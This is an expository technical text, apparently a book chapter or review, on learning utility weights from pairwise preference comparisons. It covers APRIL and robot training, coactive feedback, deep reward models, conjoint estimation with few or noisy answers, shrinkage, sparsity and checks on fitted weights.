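### One comparison per round

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, reduced the expert's work to one comparison per round, between the new run and the best run so far. They also replaced the exploration term with a criterion that considers both possible answers. For each candidate x, the program fits two weight vectors. The first, w⁺, fits the archive plus the assumption that x beats the best run x*. The second, w⁻, fits the archive plus the assumption that x* beats x. The candidate's score is

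w⁺·φ(x)/F(w⁺) + w⁻·φ(x*)/F(w⁻),

where F is the minimum of the soft-margin objective. If an assumption conflicts with earlier answers, the program needs long weights or a lot of slack to fit it, so F is large and that outcome counts for little.

For example, suppose a robot has three sensor states: turning on the spot, following a wall and crossing open floor. The features are the shares of time it spends in each. The expert preferred (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (1, 0, 0), which gives w = (−1, 1, 0). One candidate, (0.1, 0.9, 0), follows the wall for longer, and the other, (0, 0.5, 0.5), crosses open floor for the first time. Their utilities are 0.8 and 0.5, so the fitted weights alone favor the wall follower. With C = 100, the value in the paper, the new scores are 0.64 and 0.75, so the expert sees the run across open floor. The archive already implies that the wall follower would win its comparison,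 but the other run could plausibly win or lose.

This score approximates an average over the version space, which would take too long to compute for every candidate. On artificial problems with 10 to 100 features, the score came close to an estimate from 10,000 sampled weight vectors, though it got less accurate as features were added. The score also lacks the guarantees of the exact criterion.

### Features from the robot's own sensors

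Engineers often choose features such as a car's speed or its distance from the road. A swarm robot can't measure its distance to a target, so Akrour and colleagues derive the features from its log. At each time step, the robot records eight infrared readings and two motor values. These ten numbers become a new sensor state if every state stored so far differs from them by more than 0.45 in at least one number. The feature φᵢ(x) is the share of time that run x spent in or near state i. When the robot discovers a new state, all earlier runs get a zero for it, so the old comparisons remain usable.

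The 121 network parameters would have been simpler features, but they describe behavior poorly because a tiny change to one of them can make the robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle and end up somewhere else. When Akrour and colleagues fitted the utility to the parameters, the robot learned no faster than without one.

Time shares also discard the order of events in a run and how long it lasted. A run that visits the dock and then the charger has the same features as one that visits them in the reverse order, so no weights can express a preference between them. The infrared sensors reach only 6 cm, so all places far from a wall look alike. If an expert prefers the robot to be in one open area rather than another, the features cannot explain the expert's answers. A finer threshold than 0.45 separates more situations, but the number of states grows exponentially with the precision,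 and each state needs a weight.

The expert may also like or dislike only one moment of a long run, but the comparison applies to the whole run. The program therefore spreads the credit or blame over every state where the two runs differ. Akrour and colleagues name this as a problem for future work in all three of their main papers.

Some preferences cannot be represented by any utility, whatever the features are. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who judges a robot on position, speed and stability and prefers whichever behavior is better on two of the three. If three behaviors score (3, 2, 1), (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 3), the second beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third, so no utility can satisfy all three comparisons.

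### How many rankings it took

In the experiments of 2011 and 2012, a computer took the expert's place and ranked the runs by a formula for the true goal. The learning program had no access to this formula. The results therefore show how the loop performs when the expert is consistent and never gets tired.

In the first task, a simulated robot had to cross a maze. It reached the target after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 when the same search relied on the expert's judgments without a fitted utility. A search that only looked for new behaviour did worse than either. In the second task, two robots with the same policy had to explore an arena while staying close together, and the fitted utility made learning about ten times faster. These counts understate the expert's work, because the expert must also place each new run in the ranking. Sorting 39 runs takes a person about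 150 pairwise comparisons, even with an efficient method.

APRIL's counts are easier to interpret, since each round is one comparison. Akrour and colleagues compared it with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstration, on two tasks. One was driving an underpowered car up a mountain, and the other was setting a cancer drug's dose over twelve months to minimize the final sum of tumor size and toxicity. Inverse reinforcement learning needed seven rounds for the car and two for the drug. APRIL caught up after about 15 rounds in both, using one-bit answers instead of a demonstration by an expert who could already perform the task. A general-purpose optimizer that used no fitted utility did not catch up on either task within the rounds tested.

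In later work, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, also tried the approach on the e-puck, a small physical robot.

### When the weights choose the data

In the archive loop, the weights determine which runs the expert sees next, so a mistake that distorts the weights can also keep the expert from seeing the runs that would correct it. With a fixed questionnaire, a wrong answer still distorts the weights but doesn't change the other questions.

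Suppose the expert in the three-state example wrongly rejects the run across open floor. The weights become (0, 2, −2), and the robot now favors runs that stay near the wall. As long as the expert compares only such runs, every new difference vector has a zero for open floor. Only the mistaken comparison then affects the open-floor weight, so that weight cannot rise above zero, however many correct answers follow.

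The exploration term in the 2011 version offers little protection. The rejected run is in the archive, so a similar run no longer counts as new. The program also lowers α when a demonstration fails to improve on the previous one and raises it when one succeeds. Exploration therefore shrinks after repeated failures, which are what we would expect when the weights are wrong. The simulated experts in the 2011 and 2012 experiments made no mistakes, so those experiments could not show how serious this problem is.

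Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, point out that real experts are most likely to err on early runs, which are all so poor that none seems better than another, and on late runs, which are all so good that the differences are hard to see. *Interactive Robot Education*, an earlier paper by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, also mentions experts who lose interest.

The 2014 method gives up the support vector machine and keeps a probability distribution over weight vectors. It assumes that the expert always answers correctly when the utility gap between two runs is larger than some threshold δ. For a smaller gap z, the probability of a correct answer is (δ + z)/(2δ), which falls to one half as the gap disappears. With δ = 0.5 and a gap of 0.1, for example, it is 60%. The method doesn't know δ and treats every value from 0 to M as equally likely. Averaging over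 these values gives a correct answer the probability

½ + (z/2M)(1 + ln(M/z)).

With M = 1, this is about 67% for a gap of 0.1 and 92% for a gap of 0.5. After each answer, the program multiplies the probability of each weight vector by the chance that an expert with those weights would give that answer. A mistake makes the true weights less likely but rules them out only if the gap was larger than M. The threshold may differ from one answer to the next, so one bad mistake does not make the program treat the expert as unreliable from then on.

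The program needed about 30 comparisons to learn a target behavior in a grid of 25 cells, 15 to keep a simulated bicycle upright and 2 to balance a pole on a cart. An earlier Bayesian method by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had needed about 20 for the bicycle and 15 for the pole. Nao, a humanoid robot, learned to reach a target pose such as a raised hand after 10 comparisons when the task had 13 states, and after 24 comparisons when it had 20 states.

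The grid varied both the reliability of the simulated expert and the reliability that the program assumed. Akrour and colleagues did not expect to find that equally reliable experts made more mistakes when the program assumed they were unreliable. When the program assumes the expert is reliable, it learns faster from each answer and soon demonstrates better runs, which are easier to tell apart. When it assumes the expert is unreliable, it keeps showing poor runs, and the expert's errors on those runs slow its learning further. They call this a cumulative advantage or disadvantage and conclude that a good start is very important.

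That is the clearest evidence that early errors lead to more errors in this loop. It doesn't show that more trust is always better, because in every setting the program assumed the expert was no more reliable than they really were. If the program trusted the expert too much, we would expect an early mistake to do more damage.

Another way to keep the archive from filling up only with runs that suit the current best guess is to draw utilities at random. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also keep a probability distribution over linear utilities, with features that count how often a run takes each action in each state. In every round, they draw two utilities from the distribution and have the robot follow the best policy for each. Even a utility that the answers so far make unlikely therefore has some chance of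 determining a run. They prove that the average regret eventually shrinks toward zero if the probability of preferring one run grows linearly with the utility gap.

### Users who correct the robot

The expert can also avoid this circularity by supplying behavior the robot would not have tried. In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) let users do this with two robots, Baxter at a grocery checkout and PR2 on household chores. The robots could already avoid collisions, but they had to learn preferences such as keeping a knife away from people or not carrying heavy things over eggs.

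The utility of a trajectory y in situation s has two parts, each with its own weights:

u(s, y) = w_O·φ_O(s, y) + w_E·φ_E(s, y).

The first part covers the objects that the robot's load passes. Every object has a list of properties, such as heavy, fragile, sharp, hot, liquid or electronic. Whenever the load comes close to another object or passes above it, the program records the distance in three directions and whether the object is directly underneath. Each pair of properties has separate weights for these four numbers, so six properties require 36 × 4 = 144 weights. This lets the robot apply what it learns to other objects with the same properties. If a user objects to a metal box passing over a glass table, the robot adjusts the weights for "heavy above fragile", which also apply when another heavy object passes over a carton of eggs.

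The second part has 75 features for the movement itself. Of these, 27 describe the arm's position, 28 the load's tilt and shaking, and 20 its distance from the goal and nearby surfaces.

A randomized planner generates a set of possible trajectories, and the robot ranks them by estimated utility. Users can watch the trajectories in a simulator and click one that is better than the robot's first choice, or they can correct a point on the path. On Baxter, they take hold of the arm, which becomes nearly weightless, and move it. On PR2, they drag a marker on a screen. Jain and colleagues recommend correcting a point when the top trajectories are all bad but in the right order, because re-ranking cannot help in that case. After either kind of feedback, the robot updates both sets of weights with the preference perceptron, whose regret bound still applies.

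To compare learning methods, Jain and colleagues had experts rate 3,400 trajectories from 1 to 5. The table gives the rating of each method's top-ranked trajectory as a share of the highest rating available, averaged over 20 rounds of feedback.

| Method | Grocery checkout | Household chores |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that only avoids collisions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Preferences coded by hand | 0.57 | 0.44 |
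| Structured support vector machine | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Preference perceptron | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The support vector machine did badly even though Jain and colleagues chose its C with hindsight. Following maximum margin planning, it treated each correction as the best possible trajectory and required it to score higher than every alternative. The users had only improved on the robot's proposal, so many of those constraints were false, and they increasingly contradicted each other as the data grew. Requiring only that the correction rank above the original proposal would have avoided this. The result therefore shows the danger of treating an improvement as an optimum, and gives little evidence about the margin itself.

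In the user study, five people trained Baxter and two trained PR2, each on ten tasks. On average, they re-ranked the trajectories about three times per task and corrected a point about twice, with more corrections on the harder tasks. Training Baxter took 5.5 minutes per task. The users then rated the results from 1 to 5. Baxter's five users gave their own trajectories 3.8 on average and other people's 3.6, and two of them rated other people's trajectories higher than their own. This suggests that most of what the robot learned was common to all of them, though the evidence is weak with so few people.

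The users relied on the two kinds of feedback in different proportions, depending on the person and the task. Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021), in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, took this variation as a reason to accept many kinds of feedback at once. A response can be a comparison, a corrected action or an instruction such as "avoid doors". They convert each response into a loss for every available action and apply the same hinge loss as the structured support vector machine. They tested the method with simulated teachers and a simulated car.

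### Short clips and neural networks

The utility in the archive loop is an average over time. If each reading belongs to one sensor state, w·φ(x) is the average weight of the states the robot passed through. Later methods keep this form but use a neural network to compute the value of each moment from the robot's state and action, without a list of sensor states. According to Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) were the first to do this with a deep network, and they also replaced whole runs with short clips. The value of a clip is the sum of the values of its moments, and training adjusts the network until the Bradley–Terry model predicts the expert's choices well. The robot then uses the network as its reward in ordinary reinforcement learning.

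Short clips take less effort to judge than the long demonstrations that Akrour and colleagues used, and they narrow down which moments led to the preference. The network can learn distinctions that nobody built into the features, which made it possible to learn harder robotic tasks and Atari video games.

Abdelkareem and colleagues report that the method needs many comparisons and a great deal of interaction with the environment, while the linear methods worked with a few dozen comparisons on their simpler tasks. Novoseller and colleagues add that deep methods typically assume the robot can easily run many simulations between questions. Swarm robots cannot do this, which is why Akrour and colleagues looked for another method.

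Several later methods are designed to reduce the number of comparisons. One trains a second model to imitate the expert and answer some of the questions. Another stores the robot's past experience and recalculates its rewards whenever the network changes, and has the robot explore before the first question so that the expert starts with more varied clips. A third uses the network to label new pairs when it is confident of the answer. This could make the circular problem worse, because a network that is confident but wrong would be trained on its own mistakes. The review describes a benchmark in which the leading deep methods performed well only when the simulated expert made no mistakes.

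Features can also be learned from the way people browse, rather than from their comparisons. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) did this in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*. They asked 25 people to design signals for Kuri, a small home robot, by choosing from thousands of videos, sounds and head movements. Each search displayed up to a hundred options, and people tried out those that looked interesting. The researchers then trained a network to give similar features to the options a person had tried and different features to those the person had ignored. For 42 new people, these features captured preferences better, and after fewer questions, than features learned from the robot's behaviors alone. The researchers fitted both linear and neural utilities to the results, so a linear utility can still be used when a network supplies the features.

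## When there are only a few comparisons

The program returns a single weight vector even when many others also fit the answers. Its output does not show which parts of that vector come from the person's answers and which come from the length penalty, and with only a few comparisons the penalty can determine much of the result.

### One answer, then two

Suppose flats are scored on space and quiet, and we know only that a person prefers A = (3, 1) to B = (1, 2). The program returns the weights w = (0.4, −0.2), which penalize quiet even though the person never expressed a dislike of it. The program finds the shortest weight vector that puts A's utility at least 1 above B's, and that vector rewards what A has more of and penalizes what B has more of. With these weights, a flat with as much space as A but no quiet, (3, 0), gets a utility of 1.2 and ranks above A, which gets 1.0. For any single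 comparison, the solution is d/‖d‖², where d is the preferred option's scores minus the other option's, so every feature on which the preferred option scored lower gets a negative weight.

If the person then prefers B to C, the negative weight disappears. Every positive weight vector with w₂/w₁ between 0.5 and 2 now fits both answers, and the program picks (1, 1) only because it is the shortest one with both gaps at least 1. A person with true weights of (1, 1.8) would have given the same two answers. The program rejects those weights only because they must be scaled up to (5, 9), about seven times as long as (1, 1), to reach the required gaps.

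This person now has to choose between a large, noisy flat (3, 0) and a small, quiet one (0, 2), so the difference vector is d = (3, −2). Under w = (1, 1), the large flat has the higher utility, 3 against 2. Under w = (1, 1.8), the small one does, 3.6 against 3. The prediction changes where the second weight is 1.5 times the first. If the weights sum to 1, a fifth of the version space ranks this pair differently from the program.

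Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when different values of it would produce the same data. In the example, a few more questions would narrow the range, but with other archives no number of answers would narrow it.

### How many answers are enough

Ge and colleagues give a formula for how many error-free comparisons, drawn at random from some source, we need for prediction. The number is on the order of

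(m + log(1/δ))/ε,

where m is the number of features, ε is the share of new pairs from the same source that we are willing to order wrongly, and δ is the probability of doing worse than that. For ten features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the expression equals 130. The theorem leaves out a constant factor, so 130 is no recommendation for a questionnaire, but the formula does show what is expensive. Halving ε doubles the number and going from 10 to 20 features raises it to 230, while cutting the risk of failure from 5% to 0.1% raises it only to 169.

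The bound does not cover the weights themselves, which cannot be determined when one option in every pair is better on every feature. Ge and colleagues consider two people who each care about a single feature, one with weights (1, 0) and the other with (0, 1). Both choose the same option in every such pair, but their weight vectors are √2 apart, so any estimate is at least √2/2 from one of them.

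The support vector method returns specific weights here too. Given only that A is preferred to C, with d = (1, 1), it returns w = (0.5, 0.5). If we had instead shown the same person a pair with d = (3, 1), it would have returned (0.3, 0.1), and space would have seemed three times as important as quiet. Because w is a weighted sum of the difference vectors, the weights fitted to such an archive reflect which pairs we chose to show.

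A person who makes mistakes can be easier to learn from than one who doesn't, provided we know how the mistakes arise. Suppose one flat is better than another by 1 on size and by 0.2 on quiet. The utility gap is 0.92 for someone with weights (0.9, 0.1) and 0.28 for someone with weights (0.1, 0.9). Without noise, both would always pick the better flat, so we couldn't tell them apart from this choice. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first person picks it 72% of the time and the second 57%. We can therefore estimate the gap from how often a person picks the better flat, and the gap gives an equation for the weights.

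Ge and colleagues build on a result by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao for this model and extend it to other known forms of noise. Let ŵ be the weights that make the n observed answers most probable and w* the true weights. With probability 1 − δ,

√((1/n) Σ ((ŵ − w*)·dᵢ)²) ≤ K √((m + log(1/δ))/n)

for some constant K. The left side is the typical error in the utility gaps of the compared pairs. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many answers.

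A small error in the gaps implies a small error in the weights only if the pairs differ in every direction. The smallest eigenvalue of the matrix Σ dᵢdᵢᵀ/n measures this. It is the average squared difference between paired options along the direction in which they differ least. If half the questions compare A with B and half compare B with C, the eigenvalues are 4.5 along (1, −1) and 0.5 along (1, 1). The same error in the gaps therefore permits an error in the weights three times as large along (1, 1) as along (1, −1). This matters less for a person whose weights are nearly equal, because an error along (1, 1) mostly changes the length of w and not the ratio of the weights. But if no pair differs in, say, the number of balconies, the smallest eigenvalue is zero and the bound doesn't limit the error in that weight.

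This result depends mostly on the noise model, which implies that our two people choose a flat that is both smaller and noisier 28% and 43% of the time. Real people would probably do so very rarely, whatever their weights, and then we could learn little about the size of the gap from the frequencies. For a short questionnaire, it seems safer to show pairs that involve a real trade-off, or to choose each question based on earlier answers.

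### Sixteen weights from four choices

Chapelle and Harchaoui tested how well several methods recover each person's weights from very short questionnaires. They reused the setup of their test of adaptive questions, but each of the 100 simulated consumers answered four questions instead of 16. Each consumer had 16 weights, one for each of the four levels of the four attributes. A choice among four products provides at most two bits of information, so each consumer gave at most eight bits.

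Each consumer's weights came from a normal distribution around a common average. The error is again the distance between the true and estimated weights, with each set scaled to length 1. This distance is 0 for identical weights and about 1.41 for unrelated ones.

The comparison included two versions of hierarchical Bayes, which assumes that people's weights vary around a population average and estimates the average, the variation and the individual weights together. The standard version samples many possible weights, and the other is a fast approximation. The support vector method also used other people's answers, as described below. We added the last column to their results. It gives the approximate error from assigning everyone the true population average, and we calculated this error from the distribution of the simulated weights.

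| Answers | Tastes | Hierarchical Bayes, sampled | Hierarchical Bayes, fast | Logistic regression | Support vector method | True average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable | Similar | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Unreliable | Varied | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.16 | 0.90 | 1.16 |
| Reliable | Similar | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Reliable | Varied | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

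The support vector method was within 0.03 of the best result in every row, and where it came first it led by only 0.01. With five repetitions, that is a tie with the fast version of hierarchical Bayes. The sampled version did slightly worse, and Chapelle and Harchaoui suspect that it needed many more iterations.

When tastes were similar, no method did much better than the population average, so we could have come close to the error of 0.41 without asking the individual anything. When tastes varied, the support vector method learned something about individuals and reduced the error from 0.83 to 0.67 for reliable answers, but the estimated weights still pointed about 39 degrees away from the true ones. Logistic regression stayed within 0.01 of the average in every row, which suggests that it learned very little about how people differ.

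On real surveys the support vector method did worse. Chapelle and Harchaoui used 11 commercial data sets with between 6 and 15 questions per person and 13 to 28 attribute levels. They measured how often each method failed to predict which product a person would choose. (Their table calls this the "hit rate", but lower numbers are better.) Averaged by the number of products per question, the errors were as follows:

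| Products per question | Surveys | Support vector method | Hierarchical Bayes, fast | Hierarchical Bayes, sampled | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 15.5% | 14.5% | 16.0% | 50% |
| 3 | 4 | 35.3% | 29.0% | 27.5% | 67% |
| 4 | 3 | 37.0% | 37.3% | 29.3% | 75% |
| 5 | 2 | 55.0% | 46.0% | 49.5% | 80% |

The support vector method did worse than sampled hierarchical Bayes on eight surveys, better on two and the same on one. In the worst case, it mispredicted 45% of choices, compared with 25% for hierarchical Bayes. Chapelle and Harchaoui suspect that the gap comes from the uneven numbers of answers per person and from the penalty parameters, which they set once for the whole population. They didn't test whether fixing either problem would close the gap.

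These results are also a reason for caution about the simulations in *Generalized Robust Conjoint Estimation*, where a similar method was never worse than the best of logistic regression, hierarchical Bayes and polyhedral methods. Simulated consumers have utilities of exactly the form that the method fits, which may not be true of real consumers.

### Borrowing from other people

If a person has said nothing about quiet, other people's opinions of quiet are better evidence of how much that person values it than the length penalty is. There are several ways to use those opinions.

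Chapelle and Harchaoui add everyone else's comparisons to each person's program, with a smaller penalty on slack. The person's own answers then determine the utility in the directions they give information about, and other people's answers determine it in the rest. The program divides C, the penalty on the person's own slack, by the number of questions that person answered, and C̃, the penalty on other people's slack, by the number they answered. Chapelle and Harchaoui describe C = C̃ as treating the population as identical. But in their formula, this setting gives one person's four answers as much weight as the other 396 together, so the ratio of C to C̃ is harder to interpret than it looks.

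A simpler method fits each person separately, averages the results over everyone, and moves each person's weights part of the way toward the average. Suppose the average is (1, 1) and our person has said only that A is better than B. Moving this person's weights halfway from (0.4, −0.2) to (1, 1) gives (0.7, 0.4). The weight on quiet is now positive, and the weights correctly predict that B is better than C.

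Averaging afterwards can also cancel a person's stated preference. One person's only answer is that they prefer B to A, and their separately fitted weights are (−0.4, 0.2). Moving these weights halfway to the average gives (0.3, 0.6), which assigns A and B the same utility.

López, Maldonado and Montoya (2017), in *Simultaneous preference estimation and heterogeneity control for choice-based conjoint*, avoid this by moving the shrinkage inside the program. They fit all N people at once:

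minimize ½ Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² + θ‖wᵢ − w₀‖²) + C Σ ξ,

with the usual ranking constraints for every person. The shared vector w₀ is also unknown, and at the solution it equals the average of the wᵢ. With θ = 0 everyone has separate weights, and as θ grows the weights become more alike. If w₀ is (1, 1) and θ = 1, the person who prefers A to B again gets (0.7, 0.4). The person who prefers B to A now gets (−0.1, 0.8), which keeps the required gap of 1.

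They tested the program on four simulated populations and two real surveys. Each simulated person had 40 weights and answered twelve questions with three products each, ten for fitting and two for testing. One real survey was part of the digital camera experiment by Abernethy and colleagues and had four products per question. The other concerned a product the company did not want to disclose. The table gives the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly.

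| Data | Separate fits, answers already used | Separate fits, new answers | Averaged afterwards, new answers | Fitted together, new answers | Hierarchical Bayes, new answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, 2 of 10 attributes irrelevant | 98.3 | 54.0 | 60.0 | 65.5 | 56.3 |
| Reliable, 6 of 10 irrelevant | 98.1 | 51.8 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 50.3 |
| Unreliable, 2 of 10 irrelevant | 98.0 | 47.3 | 52.5 | 53.0 | 43.5 |
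| Unreliable, 6 of 10 irrelevant | 99.7 | 44.0 | 52.8 | 51.8 | 41.2 |
| Cameras | 92.3 | 56.4 | 58.4 | 61.2 | 58.0 |
| Undisclosed product | 95.0 | 58.6 | 59.6 | 61.6 | 57.2 |

The separate fits reproduced nearly all the answers used for training but only about half of the new ones. Forty weights can reproduce almost any set of answers to ten questions, so a near-perfect fit is no evidence that the weights are right.

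Both ways of borrowing improved the predictions on all six data sets. The gain was largest in the simulations, at 6 to 12 percentage points for the joint program. It was 5 points for cameras and 3 for the undisclosed product, where the difference was not significant at the 1% level that López and colleagues used.

Hierarchical Bayes did worse than the joint program on every data set here, but it beat the support vector method in most of Chapelle and Harchaoui's surveys. The studies used different data, implementations and ways of borrowing, so they do not settle which is better. The advantage of borrowing over separate fits is more dependable.

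Evgeniou, Pontil and Toubia had earlier used the same kind of shrinkage with the logistic loss and the squared loss, in *A Convex Optimization Approach to Modeling Consumer Heterogeneity in Conjoint Estimation*. Their method also learns the directions in which people differ and shrinks less along them. If everyone agrees about quiet but people differ widely about space, a person's unusual answer about space keeps more of its effect. Toubia and colleagues say that this method chooses the amount of shrinkage by cross-validation, whereas in hierarchical Bayes it depends partly on settings that the researcher picks in advance. They think this is probably why the newer method can predict better.

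Borrowing information from other people's answers makes unusual people look more ordinary than they are. Suppose half the customers care only about space and half only about quiet. The average gives equal weight to both and describes nobody, but the estimate for a person with few answers ends up near it. Chen et al. (2016), in *Modeling Multimodal Continuous Heterogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, address this by allowing several distinct segments, with some variation inside each. *An Affine-Subspace Shrinkage Approach to Choice-Based Conjoint Estimation* shrinks estimates toward a line or plane instead of a single point and learns its position from the data. In the example, a line through the two groups would let customers differ in how they trade space against quiet while still sharing what they have in common.

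### Assuming that few features matter

Far fewer answers are needed if a person cares about only a few features, such as five of the hundred used to describe a flat. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, prove that when only k of the m weights are non-zero, the best achievable squared error in the utility gaps falls from the order of m/n to the order of (k/n) log(m/k). For m = 100 and k = 5, the factor multiplying 1/n falls from 100 to about 15. Like the earlier bounds, these omit constant factors, so the saving in a particular questionnaire may be larger or smaller.

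Reaching this rate directly means trying all of the about 75 million sets of five features. The practical substitute is to penalize the sum of the absolute weights, |w₁| + … + |wₘ|, which tends to set many weights to exactly zero and does not require knowing k. Yao and colleagues show that the error with this penalty is at most of the order of √((k/n) log m) in general, and of (k/n) log m if the pairs also meet a condition on how they vary. The condition is roughly that, in the pairs shown, no small group of relevant features is almost interchangeable with the other features.

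The flats example shows why the condition is needed. Given only A over C, with d = (1, 1), the new penalty is equally low for (1, 0), (0, 1) and everything in between, because space and quiet rose together and the comparison doesn't show which one mattered. Given only A over B, the program returns (0.5, 0). This removes the negative weight on quiet, but it also treats quiet as irrelevant after a single answer and wrongly predicts that C is better than B. The assumption is harmful for people who care a little about many things.

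In simulations with 100 features, Yao and colleagues found that the penalty reduced the error most when few weights mattered and answers were scarce. They also tested it on human choices between chatbot responses. With 2,048 features from a language model that they left unchanged, the penalty raised accuracy on new pairs by at least 3%. When they trained the whole language model as well, the gain was 0.9%.

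Both comparisons were with fits that had no such penalty, so they don't show how much the absolute penalty would add to a support vector program, which already penalizes the squared length. On one collection, the program also kept more features when it had more data, with about 4.5% of the weights kept after 800 comparisons and 7.5% after 3,200. A weight of zero may therefore only mean that there isn't yet enough data to support that feature.

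### Signs and prior guesses

Requiring nonnegative weights (w ≥ 0) can make up for missing answers. With two features, it leaves a quarter of all possible directions for w, the same fraction left by two answers that each halve the version space. With ten features, it leaves one direction in 1,024, which would otherwise take at least ten answers.

This is the simplest remedy, but it only removes absurd weights. Given only the answer that A is better than B, the constrained program gives quiet a weight of zero, so it still ranks C above B. Given both answers, the constraint has no effect, because every weight vector that fits them is already positive. The constraint is also wrong for some people. Someone who dreads cleaning may want a smaller flat, but the program would give space a weight of zero and treat that person's consistent answers as errors.

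We can also replace the starting point. The term ½‖w‖² pulls the weights toward zero, which amounts to guessing that the person cares about nothing. With a prior guess w₀ the program becomes

minimize ½‖w − w₀‖² + C Σ ξᵢ subject to w·dᵢ ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

The guess might come from an expert, an earlier interview or a pilot study. If nothing better is available, equal weights are a reasonable choice once the features share a common scale. Toubia and colleagues note that research on consumer behavior has long found that equal weights predict well when the data contain measurement error.

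They also interpret the penalty statistically. For squared errors, it is equivalent to assuming that the weights follow a normal distribution around the guess, and the best penalty strength is the variance of the errors in the answers divided by the variance of that distribution. The weights should therefore be shrunk more strongly toward the guess when the answers are noisier or the guess is more trustworthy.

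In the support vector program, the length of the guess matters as well as its direction. Suppose we guess that space and quiet count equally, and the person then prefers B to A. Starting from (0.5, 0.5), the program moves to (−0.1, 0.8), which implies that the person dislikes space. Starting from (10, 10), it moves only to (5.6, 12.2), where quiet counts about 2.2 times as much as space, just over the factor of 2 needed to match the answer. A long guess therefore acts as a confident one, and if it is wrong, correcting it takes many answers. Answers that agree with it change nothing, because it already predicts most comparisons by a wide margin.

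A guess can also be vaguer than a weight vector. Toubia and colleagues describe a polyhedral method that accepts statements such as "the weight on this feature is above a certain value with 80% probability". This suits an expert who is sure that quietness matters but can't say what its weight should be.

### Checking a fit before using it

Two checks take little time for an archive of forty comparisons. One is to remove each comparison in turn, fit the weights again and see whether the recommendation changes. We can skip comparisons with a multiplier of zero, because removing them doesn't change the weights. Leave-one-out cross-validation uses the same refits to choose C.

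With both answers, the three flats rank A, B, C. If we remove the answer that B is better than C, the weights are (0.4, −0.2) and the order is A, C, B, so A still comes first. If we remove only the answer that A is better than B, the weights are (−0.2, 0.4) and B comes first. The recommendation of A therefore depends on the answer that A is better than B, and it would be worth confirming this with the person before acting on the recommendation.

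However, the weights can be wrong even when refits are stable. If all ten pairs in an archive have d = (1, 1), removing one leaves the fitted weights unchanged, but the archive provides no information about the ratio of the two weights.

The other check detects this by finding the smallest and largest value that each weight can take when the weights are non-negative, sum to 1, and satisfy w·dᵢ ≥ 0 for every comparison. Finding each minimum or maximum is a small linear program, so m features require 2m of them. For the ten identical pairs, the weight on space can be anything from 0 to 1. For A over B and B over C, it lies between 1/3 and 2/3.

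If the answers contradict each other, there may be no weights that satisfy all the conditions. Toubia and colleagues describe a fix from the polyhedral methods, which finds the smallest δ for which the conditions w·dᵢ ≥ −δ have a solution and uses those conditions instead. The ranges then depend on how much error we allow. With or without this fix, they are not confidence intervals, because they show which weights are possible if the answers are right, not which are likely.

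Wide ranges may not affect the decision at hand, so it is more useful to compute the range of w·d for the pair we are deciding between. If the whole range is positive, every weight vector that fits the archive gives the first option higher utility. For flats A and C, with d = (1, 1), the utility gap is always 1. We can also show that A ranks above C without a solver. The first option in a new comparison must rank higher if the difference vector is a sum of non-negative multiples of the old ones, and (1, 1) is the sum of (2, −1) and (−1, 2).

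For the large, noisy flat and the small, quiet one, writing d = (3, −2) as a combination of the answers would require a negative multiple of the second. The utility gap ranges from −0.33 to 1.33, so we cannot tell which flat this person would prefer. If we have to recommend one anyway, the large flat is safer, because the person would lose at most 0.33 in utility by taking it and could lose 1.33 by taking the small one. If we can ask one more question, this pair is a good one to ask about.

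## When answers are noisy or contradictory

People do not always give the same answer to the same question. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which participants chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. They answered 60 comparisons a day for ten days, and six of these comparisons were repeated every day. On some of these six, participants departed from their own most frequent answer 10% to 18% of the time, and more often when they found the choice difficult. Answering by coin toss each day would give a rate of about 38%.

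The soft-margin program allows for noisy or contradictory answers by adding slack. If a comparison has a gap w·d below 1, its slack is 1 − w·d, and the pattern of slacks gives some evidence of what went wrong.

### Four sources of slack

A slip is an answer the person would take back, such as a click on the wrong flat. Its slack is 1 plus the difference in utility between the two flats. With weights (1, 1) on space and quiet, flat A = (3, 1) has utility 4 and flat B = (2, 0) has utility 2, so clicking on B instead of A gives a slack of 3. Slips therefore tend to appear as a few large slacks scattered among the recorded answers.

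Near-ties cause slacks close to 1. With the same weights, flat (2, 1.1) has only 0.1 more utility than flat (1, 2). The slack is 0.9 if the person picks the better flat and 1.1 if they pick the other. So a slack near 1 is evidence that the options are close, but gives little evidence of whether the answer was right.

Keswani and colleagues distinguish response noise from preference noise, either of which can cause wrong answers when two options are nearly tied. Under response noise, the person's weights are fixed and a random error is added to the utility gap. Under preference noise, the weights themselves vary a little from one question to the next. The distinction matters when we choose pairs. Doubling every difference between two flats doubles the utility gap, which makes errors from response noise rarer. Under preference noise, it also doubles the effect of the varying weights, so the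 chance of a wrong answer stays the same.

A person's standards can also change over time. In the kidney study, many participants' fitted weights differed considerably from session to session. A person might consider every feature at first but only the most important one after twenty questions. Weights fitted to the early answers would then give small slacks for those answers and large slacks for the later ones.

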